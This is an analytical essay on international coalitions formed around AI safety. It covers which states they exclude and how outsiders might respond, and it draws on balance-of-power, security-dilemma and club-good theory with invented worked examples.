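# AI Safety Coalitions and the States They Exclude

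## What a safety-based coalition is and how a state can be left out

A safety-based coalition is a group of states that admits members according to what they commit to do about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In the simplest case, members agree on safety rules for the most advanced systems, share chips and models with each other, and deny both to other states. Some excluded states might adopt the rules and apply to join. Others might join a rival group, spend heavily on their own chips, or try to sabotage the coalition. These responses matter because a coalition that frightens outsiders into building dangerous systems faster and less carefully increases the risks it was meant to reduce.

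*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies form a coalition with three commitments: to regulate advanced AI at home, to share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and to coordinate export controls so that non-members cannot undercut the regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its supply of advanced hardware and software. The San Francisco Declaration, a shared security framework for AI supply chains, resembles parts of this proposal. The United States and nine partners signed it in November 2026 (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

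Safety by itself is a poor reward for joining a coalition. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explores the idea that protection from AI's harms is a public good, meaning that nobody can keep it from others and one country's share leaves no less for the next. If members prevent an AI-assisted epidemic, outsiders escape it too, even if they contributed nothing. A coalition that wants to reward its members therefore needs a club good, a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. The paper's stricter definition also requires that members can share the good without using it up, as with a satellite network. Access to a model nearly meets that definition, but a chip doesn't, because two data centres cannot run the same one. In the case of chips, members share permission to buy them.

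### What there is to withhold

O'Keefe defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI systems at the forefront of capabilities. A few firms in the United States and China build these systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the two countries have about ninety per cent of the computing power behind them, and that the cost of the leading edge at least doubles each year. Most states could not replace a frontier model if they lost access to it.

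Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and proposals to halt its development generally use the word in that sense. The US government has made the word ambiguous by using "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in documents of late 2026. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), uses "super intelligence (SI) chips" to mean the chips that run today's models.

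Developers train and run frontier systems on those chips. According to O'Keefe, in 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of them, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because a developer has to keep buying new generations to stay competitive. A cut-off therefore does more harm the longer it lasts.

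An export control is a legal duty to obtain a government licence before sending a listed item abroad. The US controls of October 2022 and October 2023 required a licence for chips bound for China above set performance thresholds, and also covered chipmaking equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop a barred firm from renting the same computing power over the internet, but provide no means of doing so. In November 2026 BIS addressed the renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power.

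The US government has also controlled access to models already in use. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, it switched the models off for everyone, including allied governments. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

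Restrictions on outsiders can loosen as well as tighten. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Any analysis of how outsiders responded to a coalition's controls therefore has to specify which month's controls it covers.

### Four tests for admission

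An admission criterion is the test a state must pass to join a coalition. Four kinds appear in existing and proposed AI coalitions.

- Safety conduct: what the state does about AI risk, for instance whether it regulates its developers.
- Political values: usually whether it is a democracy.
- Technical capability: whether it has laboratories, chip plants or expertise that the group needs.
- Alignment with the leading member: whether it takes that state's side in wider disputes.

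Karsia, an invented state, is a monarchy without elections that licenses every large AI training run and inspects its data centres. It would pass a test of safety conduct but fail one of political values. A group of technically capable states would have little reason to admit it, because it has no frontier developer and makes no chips. But it hosts an American base and has dropped its Chinese suppliers, so a US-led group that selects members by geopolitical alignment would be comfortable with it as a partner.

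If Karsia scrapped its inspections, a coalition that really selects members for safety would have to expel it, while one that selects for political alignment would probably let it stay. The behaviour a coalition tolerates from its members is often better evidence of its criterion than its founding text.

Real coalitions combine several membership tests. The San Francisco Declaration brought together Japan, the United Kingdom, India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, among others, so democracy cannot have been the condition. VOA's account mentions theft, smuggling and economic coercion, but no duty on signatories to regulate their own AI developers. Alignment with Washington seems to be the best single explanation for who joined. Capability also played some part. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* quotes the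 American official in charge on how chip design, chipmaking equipment and ports can be in different countries.

Proposals tend to base membership more purely on safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would tie access to advanced chips to effective regulation. Even China could gain looser restrictions if others could verify its assurances. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and gives China a role in verifying and enforcing the rules. Its criterion is a state's willingness to stop a particular kind of AI development, regardless of its form of government. O'Keefe leaves China's membership open. Democracies would form the core of his group, but he warns that excluding China would seriously weaken it if China built an independent chip industry.

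Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that smaller groups of frontier AI states, or of like-minded states with relevant expertise, may have to deal with urgent risks first. They also note that a group of aligned countries decides more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later.

### Three ways of being outside

An excluded state is any state outside a coalition. The members may never have invited it, it may have wanted to join but been unable to pass the test, or it may have been able to pass but refused the terms. The remedy depends on the reason. A state that lacks an AI law can write one, perhaps with help, but passing laws will not get Karsia into a group that has decided not to invite it.

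China appears to be outside the San Francisco Declaration because it was not invited, although the State Department said at the launch of the parent initiative, Pax Silica, that it did not mean to isolate any one country. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are likely examples of states unable to meet a coalition's requirements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes them as large chip importers without an effective regime for regulating frontier AI, and says they could resent limits on their access. A state might also refuse to join because it has something to hide from inspectors. Ho and colleagues observe that governments may fear that international inspections will expose state secrets to their adversaries.

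It is hard to separate states that cannot pass a safety test from those that will not. If a government could pass only by opening its military laboratories, it will say that the test was impossible, and the members will say that it refused. Members can also design a test to exclude a particular state, so that an apparently neutral standard has the same effect as not inviting it.

Exclusion can also be partial. A US rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen close allies with preferential access to chips, arms-embargoed countries with almost no access, and all other countries under a cap. Allies in the capped tier complained, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

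Coalition membership also does not guarantee access to advanced chips, so the two have to be checked separately. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how the November 2026 export rule imposed new licence requirements, with some exemptions, on advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and denied "authorized" status to chip designers headquartered in Israel. All three countries signed the San Francisco Declaration that same week.

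### What outsiders can do

The mildest response is compliance, in which the outsider meets the terms whether or not it becomes a member. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, adopt those standards anyway, according to Ho and colleagues. Bandwagoning goes further, in that the outsider joins the stronger or more threatening side, for safety or for a share of the gains. A Gulf monarchy that signed an American pact mainly to secure American chips would be bandwagoning for gain.

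Hedging means keeping ties with both sides to avoid depending on either. Woodward and Rogoyski describe states that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American leverage. Anyone with enough computing power can run these models independently of the developer. Washington seems to dislike such hedging. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reported a draft US letter warning the 35 signatories of Pax Silica and a related AI statement that they could not also join China's rival framework.

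Balancing is action to offset a threatening state or group. Theorists divide it into internal balancing (building up one's own strength) and external balancing (allying with others). Satellite navigation is an example of internal balancing, or something close to it. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. China built its own system, BeiDou, and Russia revived its own, GLONASS. Europe funded Galileo, but most of the governments behind it were American allies, for whom the project was closer to a hedge.

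Soft balancing uses institutions, diplomacy and trade instead of arms or military alliances. China's control of rare earths, minerals that advanced industries need, gives it one such tool, and Korea JoongAng Daily expected Beijing to be able to use it against Washington again if talks failed. An outsider can also use a wedge strategy, rewarding or threatening some of the coalition's members to divide it. With enough partners, it can form a counter-coalition to offset or contest the existing one. China's rival AI framework is the obvious candidate. Outsiders tend to form a counter-coalition when they have the means and prefer it to joining the existing coalition on the terms available.

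An excluded state's most extreme options are sabotage and force, such as a cyberattack that disables the coalition's data centres before its lead grows too large to challenge.

A state may do several of these things at once while still cooperating. The month it criticised the San Francisco Declaration, China was also preparing talks with the United States on how the two countries could warn each other about AI safety problems.

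### Five questions for each case

The cases differ so much in age and subject that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. What was the admission criterion?
2. Could the outsider have met it?
3. What did the members withhold?
4. How threatened did the outsider feel, and what is the evidence?
5. What did the outsider do that it would not have done anyway?

Sometimes an excluded state has no criterion it could meet. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The effect of exclusion depends mainly on whether outsiders can find substitutes for what the members withhold. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the controls failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same weakness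 in attempts to control open-weight models. Chips are easier to withhold because they are physical and hard to make.

How threatened a state feels is difficult to measure because complaining takes little effort. VOA reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI and added that Beijing and Washington remained in communication about their leaders' meeting. Her answer is evidence of displeasure but only weak evidence of fear, since a government can protest to win sympathy abroad and can also keep quiet while badly alarmed. Expensive behaviour, such as paying more for a second supplier that works less well, is harder to fake.

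The fifth question is the hardest because nobody can observe what the outsider would have done if the coalition had never formed. China made domestic chips a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, seven years before the export controls of October 2022, though the controls may well have sped up its pursuit of its own chip industry. Compliance is also hard to attribute to pressure. If states adopt FATF standards because they think the standards serve their interests, some might have done so without any pressure.

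It is even harder to tell whether exclusion causes resistance because leading states usually leave out countries they already distrust, and those countries had reasons to resist them before any coalition existed. The rare-earth controls, for example, are part of a dispute that also covers tariffs and chips, so it would be rash to attribute them to one AI pact.

An expensive policy that begins soon after exclusion and has no other obvious use is a fair sign that a state is responding to being excluded. So is a difference in behaviour between two similar states when only one was admitted. Even timing can mislead, though, because governments often react to a coalition they only expect. The AI groupings are also young, which makes slower responses harder to observe. Governments held the first AI Safety Summit only in 2023, and a state that decided that year to build its own chip industry would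 still be building it. Outsiders' slower responses are easier to see in regimes that have existed for decades, such as those governing nuclear exports and money laundering.

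## How perceived threat shapes alliances

International relations scholars have argued for decades about what states do when a stronger group forms without them, with some expecting outsiders to resist it and others expecting many to join. They also disagree about what provokes resistance. If power alone provokes it, a strong AI coalition can do little to calm outsiders, but if hostile intentions matter too, the members' conduct could change how outsiders respond.

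Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that because no government stands above states to protect them, each must look after itself, and a great concentration of power endangers everyone outside it. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Schweller quotes Waltz's reasoning that states would join the stronger side if they wanted as much power as possible, but their first concern is to keep the position they have. They therefore prefer the weaker of two coalitions. On this view, an excluded great power would resist a coalition that held most of the world's advanced computing power, even if every member had joined only to prevent accidents.

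### From power to threat

Stephen Walt revised balance-of-power theory in the 1980s by arguing that states balance against threats rather than power alone. In his account, the threat a state poses depends on its aggregate power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why the United States attracted more allies than the Soviet Union during the Cold War even though it was stronger. Most of those allies thought Soviet intentions were more aggressive.

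In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, Walt (1985) argues that balancing against a dominant power is usually safer than allying with it, or bandwagoning. A state that lets the power grow unchecked risks its own survival, and a state that allies with it has to trust it to stay benevolent. Walt expects bandwagoning to be more likely when a state is too weak to affect the outcome, has no available allies, or can see that one side has nearly won a war.

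In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt tested the theory on Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, from the Baghdad Pact to the Camp David Accords, and found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. The Baghdad Pact is a useful comparison for AI coalitions because Egypt formed a counter-coalition even though the Pact was aimed at a different country. Britain, Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Pakistan formed the Pact in 1955 to contain the Soviet Union. Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, saw it as a way for Britain to keep its influence over the Arab world and for Iraq, his rival, to lead it. He signed defence pacts with Syria and Saudi Arabia and bought arms from the Soviet bloc.

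Morrow (1991), in *Alliances and Asymmetry*, finds Walt's result unsurprising. Threats come from disagreements, and allies need something to agree on, so a state will seldom have enough in common with a country threatening it to form an alliance. He describes two ways such states can still ally. Both may face a threat from a third party, as Jordan and Egypt did when they aligned just before the Six Day War of 1967, or the threatening side may drop the threat in return for concessions. Something like this happened in 1990, when Moscow accepted a united Germany inside NATO after negotiators offered it large loans and other concessions.

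An AI coalition could use either route. Its members and a rival might come to see AI itself as a common threat, or the members might offer the rival access to chips and a say in the rules.

Balancing and bandwagoning also do not cover every response to a threat. *Unity in Action*, a study of Middle Eastern alignments between 1966 and 1993, argues that Walt overemphasizes the choice between the two. Many states outside today's AI groupings buy from both the United States and China, and neither label describes them well.

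### The four factors in an AI coalition

Walt was writing about states with armies, so applying his factors to AI takes some guesswork. Aggregate power is the easiest to apply. The United States and its allies were rich and well armed before large language models existed, and a coalition helps them use more of that power together. If shared chips also speed up members' research and weapons design, outsiders will face a gap that widens every year. They have to react to a forecast of that gap, and AI forecasts differ so much that two governments could reasonably disagree about whether to be alarmed by the same coalition.

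In Walt's theory, proximity matters because armies and navies are harder to use far from home. It seems at first not to matter for cyberattacks, which can cross an ocean in under a second. If distance made no difference, a coalition strong in cyber capability would worry states on every continent, which a land army rarely does.

A cyberattacker needs a way into the target's systems. A country that runs its banks and ministries on coalition members' software and cloud services gives those members many openings, and they can also switch those services off. Technological dependence therefore probably matters for cyber threats in much the way that proximity matters for threats from armies. Heavily dependent states have the most to fear from the coalition, but they would also lose the most by resisting it. Distance still limits physical force, since a missile has to be placed within range even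 if AI improves its aim.

Offensive capability is hard for an outsider to judge. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them in other people's systems. The purpose of chips is even harder to judge, since the same data centre can run models for a hospital and a missile designer. An outsider who can't inspect the data centre will probably assume that its use is offensive. The members' control over chip supplies is also a means of attack, because they can stop an outsider's AI projects by refusing a licence.

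Members have most control over how outsiders see their intentions, but a safety motive is hard to prove. A coalition trying to prevent disasters and one trying to dominate might both begin by keeping advanced chips from rivals, so outsiders have to look for conduct that would distinguish them. Members worried about safety should slow their own developers when tests go badly, even if they lose money or part of their lead, and should admit a rival that accepts inspection. Members seeking dominance would exempt themselves from the rules and add a new condition when the rival met an existing one.

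By this standard, the San Francisco Declaration gives Beijing little evidence of a safety motive, because accounts of it don't mention any requirement that signatories regulate their own AI developers. A stricter agreement would be more convincing, although motives would still be mixed. One ministry may support chip controls to prevent accidents, while another supports them to preserve a military advantage. Even if Beijing judges a current government's motives correctly, the next government may have different ones.

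### When one side's safety alarms another

Outsiders may have good reason to fear a coalition even when its members mean no harm. The security dilemma, as Jervis (1978) describes it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, depended on imports and needed a navy strong enough to prevent a blockade, but such a navy could also cut off another country's trade. German leaders understood that their colonies and shipping would be vulnerable in any quarrel with Britain, whatever the British intended. Similarly, a coalition that can deny chips to reckless AI developers can also deny them to careful ones.

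Jervis uses two games to show how trust breaks down. In each, two sides choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. For an AI coalition and an outsider, cooperating could mean developing AI cautiously and defecting could mean racing ahead. The games differ only in which outcome each side likes best:

- In the Stag Hunt, a side prefers mutual caution, then racing alone, then both racing, and last of all being cautious while the other races.
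- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a side prefers racing alone, then mutual caution, then both racing, and again being cautious alone comes last.

In a Stag Hunt, both sides can get what they most want, but only if each trusts the other to be cautious. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. An outsider who asks about the coalition's motives is in effect asking which game it is in, because a coalition that truly cares about safety has Stag Hunt preferences, while one that wants to dominate has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences.

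Being the only cautious side is the worst outcome in both games, and Jervis thinks fear of it drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A coalition can therefore encourage caution by making that outcome less harmful. For instance, it could guarantee an outsider continued access to essential AI services if the outsider slows its own development.

Jervis adds that cooperation is easiest when each side could survive being cheated but would suffer in the long run if cooperation collapsed. A coalition that needs nothing from outsiders does not meet the second condition, so outsiders have no leverage over it. China has such leverage because coalition members need its rare earths. If the members replace these with their own supplies, they become more secure, but China has less reason to trust their restraint.

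Two conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which Jervis partly treats as a question of cost. Suppose a coalition spends an extra $100 million on offensive cyber tools, and an outsider can restore its security by spending $50 million on defence. If each side keeps responding with half of what the other just spent, their combined extra spending never exceeds $200 million. If each side instead has to spend one and a half times what the other just spent, the amounts rise from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million and keep growing. Jervis also asks whether striking first gives a state an advantage, because a crisis is much more dangerous when it does.

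The other condition is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without threatening anyone, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by what it builds. The two conditions produce four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma exists, but states can often all be reasonably safe |
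| **Offence and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states get some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to build offensive forces |

A coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to outsiders belongs in the top row, because chips have no visible purpose until they run a program. Inspections that showed outsiders what the members were training could move the coalition down a row. The column is harder to settle because it depends on whether AI favours offence or defence. Offence has the advantage if AI finds security flaws faster than defenders can fix them, or if a short lead lets the leader disarm everyone else. Defence has the advantage if AI repairs systems faster than it breaks into them, or if followers can copy a leader's advances cheaply.

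Nobody can yet be sure which is true, and what governments believe may matter more. Before 1914, most European leaders thought attacking was easier than defending. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but by then their belief had fed an arms race and given both sides reasons to move first. An outside state that thinks a lead in AI will be decisive is in the doubly dangerous case whether or not it is right, and has a motive to race or to sabotage the members' projects early, while one that expects to catch up can wait. Members that boast about winning permanent superiority therefore make their rivals' most dangerous belief more plausible.

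Jervis saw submarine-launched missiles as a partial solution to the security dilemma for nuclear weapons. In the 1970s these missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy most military targets and were poorly suited to attacking other submarines, so one side could build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. It is hard to think of an equally clear separation between offensive and defensive capabilities for AI. A coalition could at least share software patches with outsiders, which would protect them without helping them much to attack anyone.

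### Joining for gain

Walt's theory explains less about states that don't feel threatened, and Schweller argues that this distorts Walt's results. Walt defined bandwagoning as siding with the source of danger, so he counted only states that faced a serious threat and either resisted it or gave in. States that can resist rarely give in. But states also join the stronger side for gain. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly for a share of the spoils, and Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 for much the same reason.

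Schweller argues that states balance to avoid losses and usually bandwagon to make gains. If so, a coalition attracts bandwagoning states more through promises than threats. An AI coalition can promise benefits such as chips, data centres and early access to models, and an outsider with no strong view on AI safety might join for those alone. The prospect of gain can also draw states to a rival coalition. Schweller observes that dissatisfied states tend to move away from declining powers and towards rising ones, so a government that resents American influence and thinks China is rising might join a Chinese-led group for what it could gain.

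A government's insecurity at home can also affect which states it sides with. Schweller describes work by Deborah Larson and Steven David on fragile governments that side with a hostile power to deal with more dangerous enemies, often domestic ones. Karsia's king, in the earlier example, might accept a coalition's terms because its money and technology would help him stay on the throne. Schweller thinks Walt can fairly answer that such a ruler is still balancing against the greatest threat to his survival. Even so, knowing about the king's domestic enemies would help anyone trying to predict Karsia's foreign policy.

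Walt also tested whether material rewards win allies and, according to Schweller, found that economic and military aid had little effect on alignments in the Middle East. This is evidence that chip access alone would not hold a coalition together. But Cold War governments that lost one superpower's aid could often turn to the other, whereas buyers of the most advanced chips have had few alternatives. Walt's finding should apply better as Chinese chips improve. Club models address how members divide such benefits and when an outsider finds them worth the conditions of joining.

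### Soft balancing and its critics

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no equal, yet the other major powers did not form a military alliance against it. This was a problem for Waltz's theory. Walt argued that most of them did not feel threatened. In 2005 the political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued that states had turned to soft balancing to delay and frustrate American policy. The main example was the run-up to the 2003 Iraq war, when France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations and Turkey refused to let American ground troops invade from its territory.

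Two other pairs of scholars objected the same year. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth pointed out that governments obstruct one another for many reasons besides fear of a dominant power, such as trade interests, regional problems and voters at home. The Turkish public, for instance, strongly opposed the war. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander argued that soft balancing looked the same as ordinary diplomatic friction. If every disagreement with Washington counts as balancing, no evidence could show that balancing is absent. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on a blog by international relations scholars, also calls the label a mistake, although its author wanted to sort the kinds of behaviour it covers.

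Here too, costly behaviour with no other obvious purpose is the best evidence. A state that votes against a coalition's AI rules because they would raise its firms' costs is following its commercial interest. If a state instead gives up profitable sales of a mineral to slow the members' chip production, soft balancing is a more convincing description, though the critics could still suspect another motive.

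### What the historical record shows

Most of the theory grew out of modern European history, in which coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents eight case studies from outside modern Europe, in which single powers repeatedly came to dominate. These results contradict any theory in which international systems tend towards balance. The book *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects this work, with cases including ancient Assyria, Rome and China.

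States may balance against a rising power and still fail to stop it. In ancient China, several states allied more than once against the rising state of Qin. Qin divided them with bribes and separate deals, and by 221 BCE it had conquered them all. An AI coalition could try a similar strategy by offering chips to the weaker members of a rival group. Even if an excluded great power tries to organise resistance, its potential partners may leave the burden to one another or accept a better offer from the coalition.

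In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Jack Levy and William Thompson report that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe. These powers did not do so against weaker leading land powers, or against sea powers that posed a comparable threat of dominance in the wider world.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, extended the comparison over five centuries of alliances. In the global maritime system, states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leading sea power when power was more concentrated. They also allied with the leader more often than against it, and in larger alliances. This is close to the reverse of what Waltz's theory would suggest. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

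An American-led AI coalition resembles a sea power in that it works through trade and control of supply routes, and its members have shown no sign of wanting to annex China. If the pattern holds, most states will prefer to work with it. There are two reasons to doubt this. Leading sea powers attracted partners while they wanted trade, whereas a coalition that withholds chips is closing a market. And if outsiders come to believe that advanced AI could disable their armed forces or overthrow their governments, they will see a threat to their homelands, which is what states feared from the great land powers.

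### What each theory predicts

Some of the theories answer different questions. Christensen and Snyder point out in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that Waltz's theory concerns patterns in the international system as a whole, such as whether balances of power keep forming, but many scholars apply it to the choices of particular states. The first row of the table also applies it this way, so one government's surprising choice would not refute Waltz's theory.

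If outsiders resist a strong coalition equally hard whether it is generous or hostile, that supports Waltz. If they resist less after its members accept inspections, even though the balance of power has not changed, that supports Walt and Jervis. If states join even though neither side threatens them, that supports Schweller.

In the table, a great power is a state that could build most of an AI industry itself, as China is trying to do. A middle power has something the coalition's members want but cannot make substitutes for their chips, and a small state has little influence over either side. None of the authors was writing about AI, so the entries apply their arguments to a new subject.

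| Theory | Great power left outside | Middle power left outside | Small state left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (Waltz) | Builds its own chips and models and seeks allies, whatever the members' motives | Leans towards the weaker side if its support would count | Avoids confrontation, since it cannot change the outcome |
| Balance of threat (Walt) | Balances if the members seem hostile, and may tolerate them if they don't | Balances if it feels threatened and has allies | Gives in to a threatening coalition if no ally will protect it |
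| Security dilemma (Jervis) | Races or strikes early if it thinks a lead is decisive and cannot verify the members' aims; otherwise waits | Reduces its dependence and asks for guarantees | Looks for shelter in a larger, safer group |
| Bandwagoning for profit (Schweller) | Resists if satisfied with its present position; may join, or lead a rival group, if it sees more to gain | Joins the side that offers more | Joins for chips, money or help in keeping its government in power |
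| Soft balancing (Pape; Paul) | Contests the coalition's rules in international bodies and restricts key exports | Withholds votes, bases or cooperation | Adds its vote to larger states' resistance, if it acts at all |
| Land and sea powers (Levy and Thompson) | Forms no counter-alliance while the coalition seeks trade and leaves its homeland alone | More likely to ally with the coalition than against it | No clear prediction, since the argument is mainly about stronger states |

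## When outsiders join a club and when they build their own

A state may join a group that it wishes had never formed. This can happen when some states are able to cooperate without the rest and leave outsiders worse off by doing so, an ability that the political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). He argues that a state that was content before can join voluntarily and still end up worse off than before anyone cooperated. It stays in because the others would carry on without it.

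Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). A trade agreement between the United States and Canada took effect in 1989 and gave Canadian exporters better access to the American market than Mexican exporters had. Mexico sought its own agreement the next year. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber argues that many developing countries embraced free trade for this reason, to avoid being left behind by their neighbours. The Mexican case can be read differently, since the government also wanted a treaty that would make its market reforms hard to reverse.

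The argument contradicts the common view that voluntary cooperation benefits every state that takes part. Gruber associates this view with Robert Keohane in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions when balance-of-power reasoning suggests they wouldn't, but disagrees with his explanation of why balancing has declined.

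If Gruber is right, a long membership list is poor evidence that an AI coalition's members like its rules. Some may have joined only to keep their supply of chips, and they would have reason to leave, or to obstruct inspections, once another supplier appeared.

### A worked example

Karsia, the invented monarchy, can illustrate the choice with invented numbers. Before any coalition exists, Karsia's position is worth 0. A coalition then forms and reserves advanced chips for its members, which makes staying out worth -10. Joining would add benefits worth 6, but foreign inspections and other obligations would subtract 9.

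Karsia could also help found a rival club. Suppose the rival would recover an amount r of Karsia's losses, at a cost of k.

| Karsia's position | Value |
|---|---|
| Before the coalition forms | 0 |
| Outside, alone | -10 |
| Inside the coalition | 6 - 9 = -3 |
| In a rival club | -10 + r - k |

Karsia would prefer a payoff of 0, but that is no longer available, so it joins and gets -3. It would choose a rival club only if that were worth more than -3, which requires r - k to exceed 7.

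If the coalition admits only democracies, Karsia can't join without ceasing to be a monarchy. It therefore compares the rival club with -10 instead of -3, and the rival only needs r to be greater than k. A weak rival with r = 5 and k = 2 would leave Karsia at -7. Karsia would ignore such a club if it could join the coalition, but because it can't, it has good reason to help found the club. A criterion that outsiders cannot meet therefore gives them reason to form weaker rival clubs than they would otherwise accept.

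Harsher penalties can make outsiders that are eligible to join keener to do so, but push ineligible ones to found a rival club. Suppose a rival club would recover half of what Karsia loses from exclusion, but impose a burden of 6. If Karsia loses 10, the rival recovers 5 and isn't worth founding. If the coalition tightens its controls until Karsia loses 16, the rival recovers 8 and becomes worthwhile. A state that could join the coalition would still do so. Reducing the burden of membership is a safer way to attract members. If the burden of inspections and other obligations on Karsia were 5 instead of 9, membership would be worth 1, and an eligible Karsia would be better off with the coalition than without it.

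In practice, r depends on which other states are excluded. Karsia alone could recover almost nothing because it makes no chips, and a small state in its position would probably just bear the loss. Several excluded states with money, engineers and a chip industry could recover much more by working together, so a coalition takes a greater risk when one criterion shuts out many capable states.

### How large a penalty brings outsiders in

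Climate economists have tried to calculate how large a penalty must be before outsiders join. Emission cuts are a public good, so each country prefers to let others pay for them. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a club whose members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton, with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent.

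Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 percent to achieve more than 90 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff.

In Nordhaus's figures, a tariff can make joining the better choice for the United States. If the other rich countries have joined at a carbon price of $25 and there is no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside, because it avoids most of the cost of cutting emissions. With a 4 percent tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of the change comes from what it gains by taxing the remaining outsiders' goods, and the rest from avoiding the tariff on its own exports.

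Stricter demands could also make the club less effective. At medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50. Most regions found the higher price so costly that they accepted the tariff instead, and because so few had joined, the tariff covered little of the outsiders' trade.

Something similar could happen with AI rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals to regulate AI models once their training passes a set amount of computation. The lowest threshold, 10²¹ operations, would cover training runs ten thousand times smaller than the highest of the basic thresholds, 10²⁵, and would burden far more developers. A coalition that began with a high threshold and many members might regulate more of the world's AI development than one that began with a low threshold and few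 members.

This lesson depends on how the danger works. The harm from emissions is roughly proportional to their amount, so a club that covers most of them achieves most of the possible benefit. But if one uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a single large outsider could undo the members' efforts. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model and notes that they would raise different design problems.

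Unlike Gruber's reluctant joiners, most outsiders in the model would not want the club to disappear. Even regions that paid the tariff usually gained, because other regions' lower emissions helped them more than the tariff hurt. Across all the versions with a tariff, regions lost in only 12 percent of cases. The losers were mainly South Africa and Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon. An AI coalition that prevented disasters could benefit outsiders in the same way, but if members used their chips mainly to get further ahead, outsiders would bear the penalty and receive little in return.

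The penalties differ too. A small tariff benefits the country that imposes it by pushing down the price that foreign sellers receive. Nordhaus regards this as an important strength, because most sanctions also hurt the side that imposes them. Refusing to sell chips costs the members' own companies revenue, so those companies will press their governments for exceptions. The refusal also gives outsiders a reason to build substitutes.

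### When outsiders hit back

Nordhaus assumed that the climate treaty would change trade law to prohibit retaliation, so outsiders in his model pay the tariff without retaliating. He also allowed only one club, so outsiders cannot found a rival. Allowing any number of clubs among 15 regions would create about a trillion possible arrangements, too many to compute, and he thought a single treaty was more natural for climate change.

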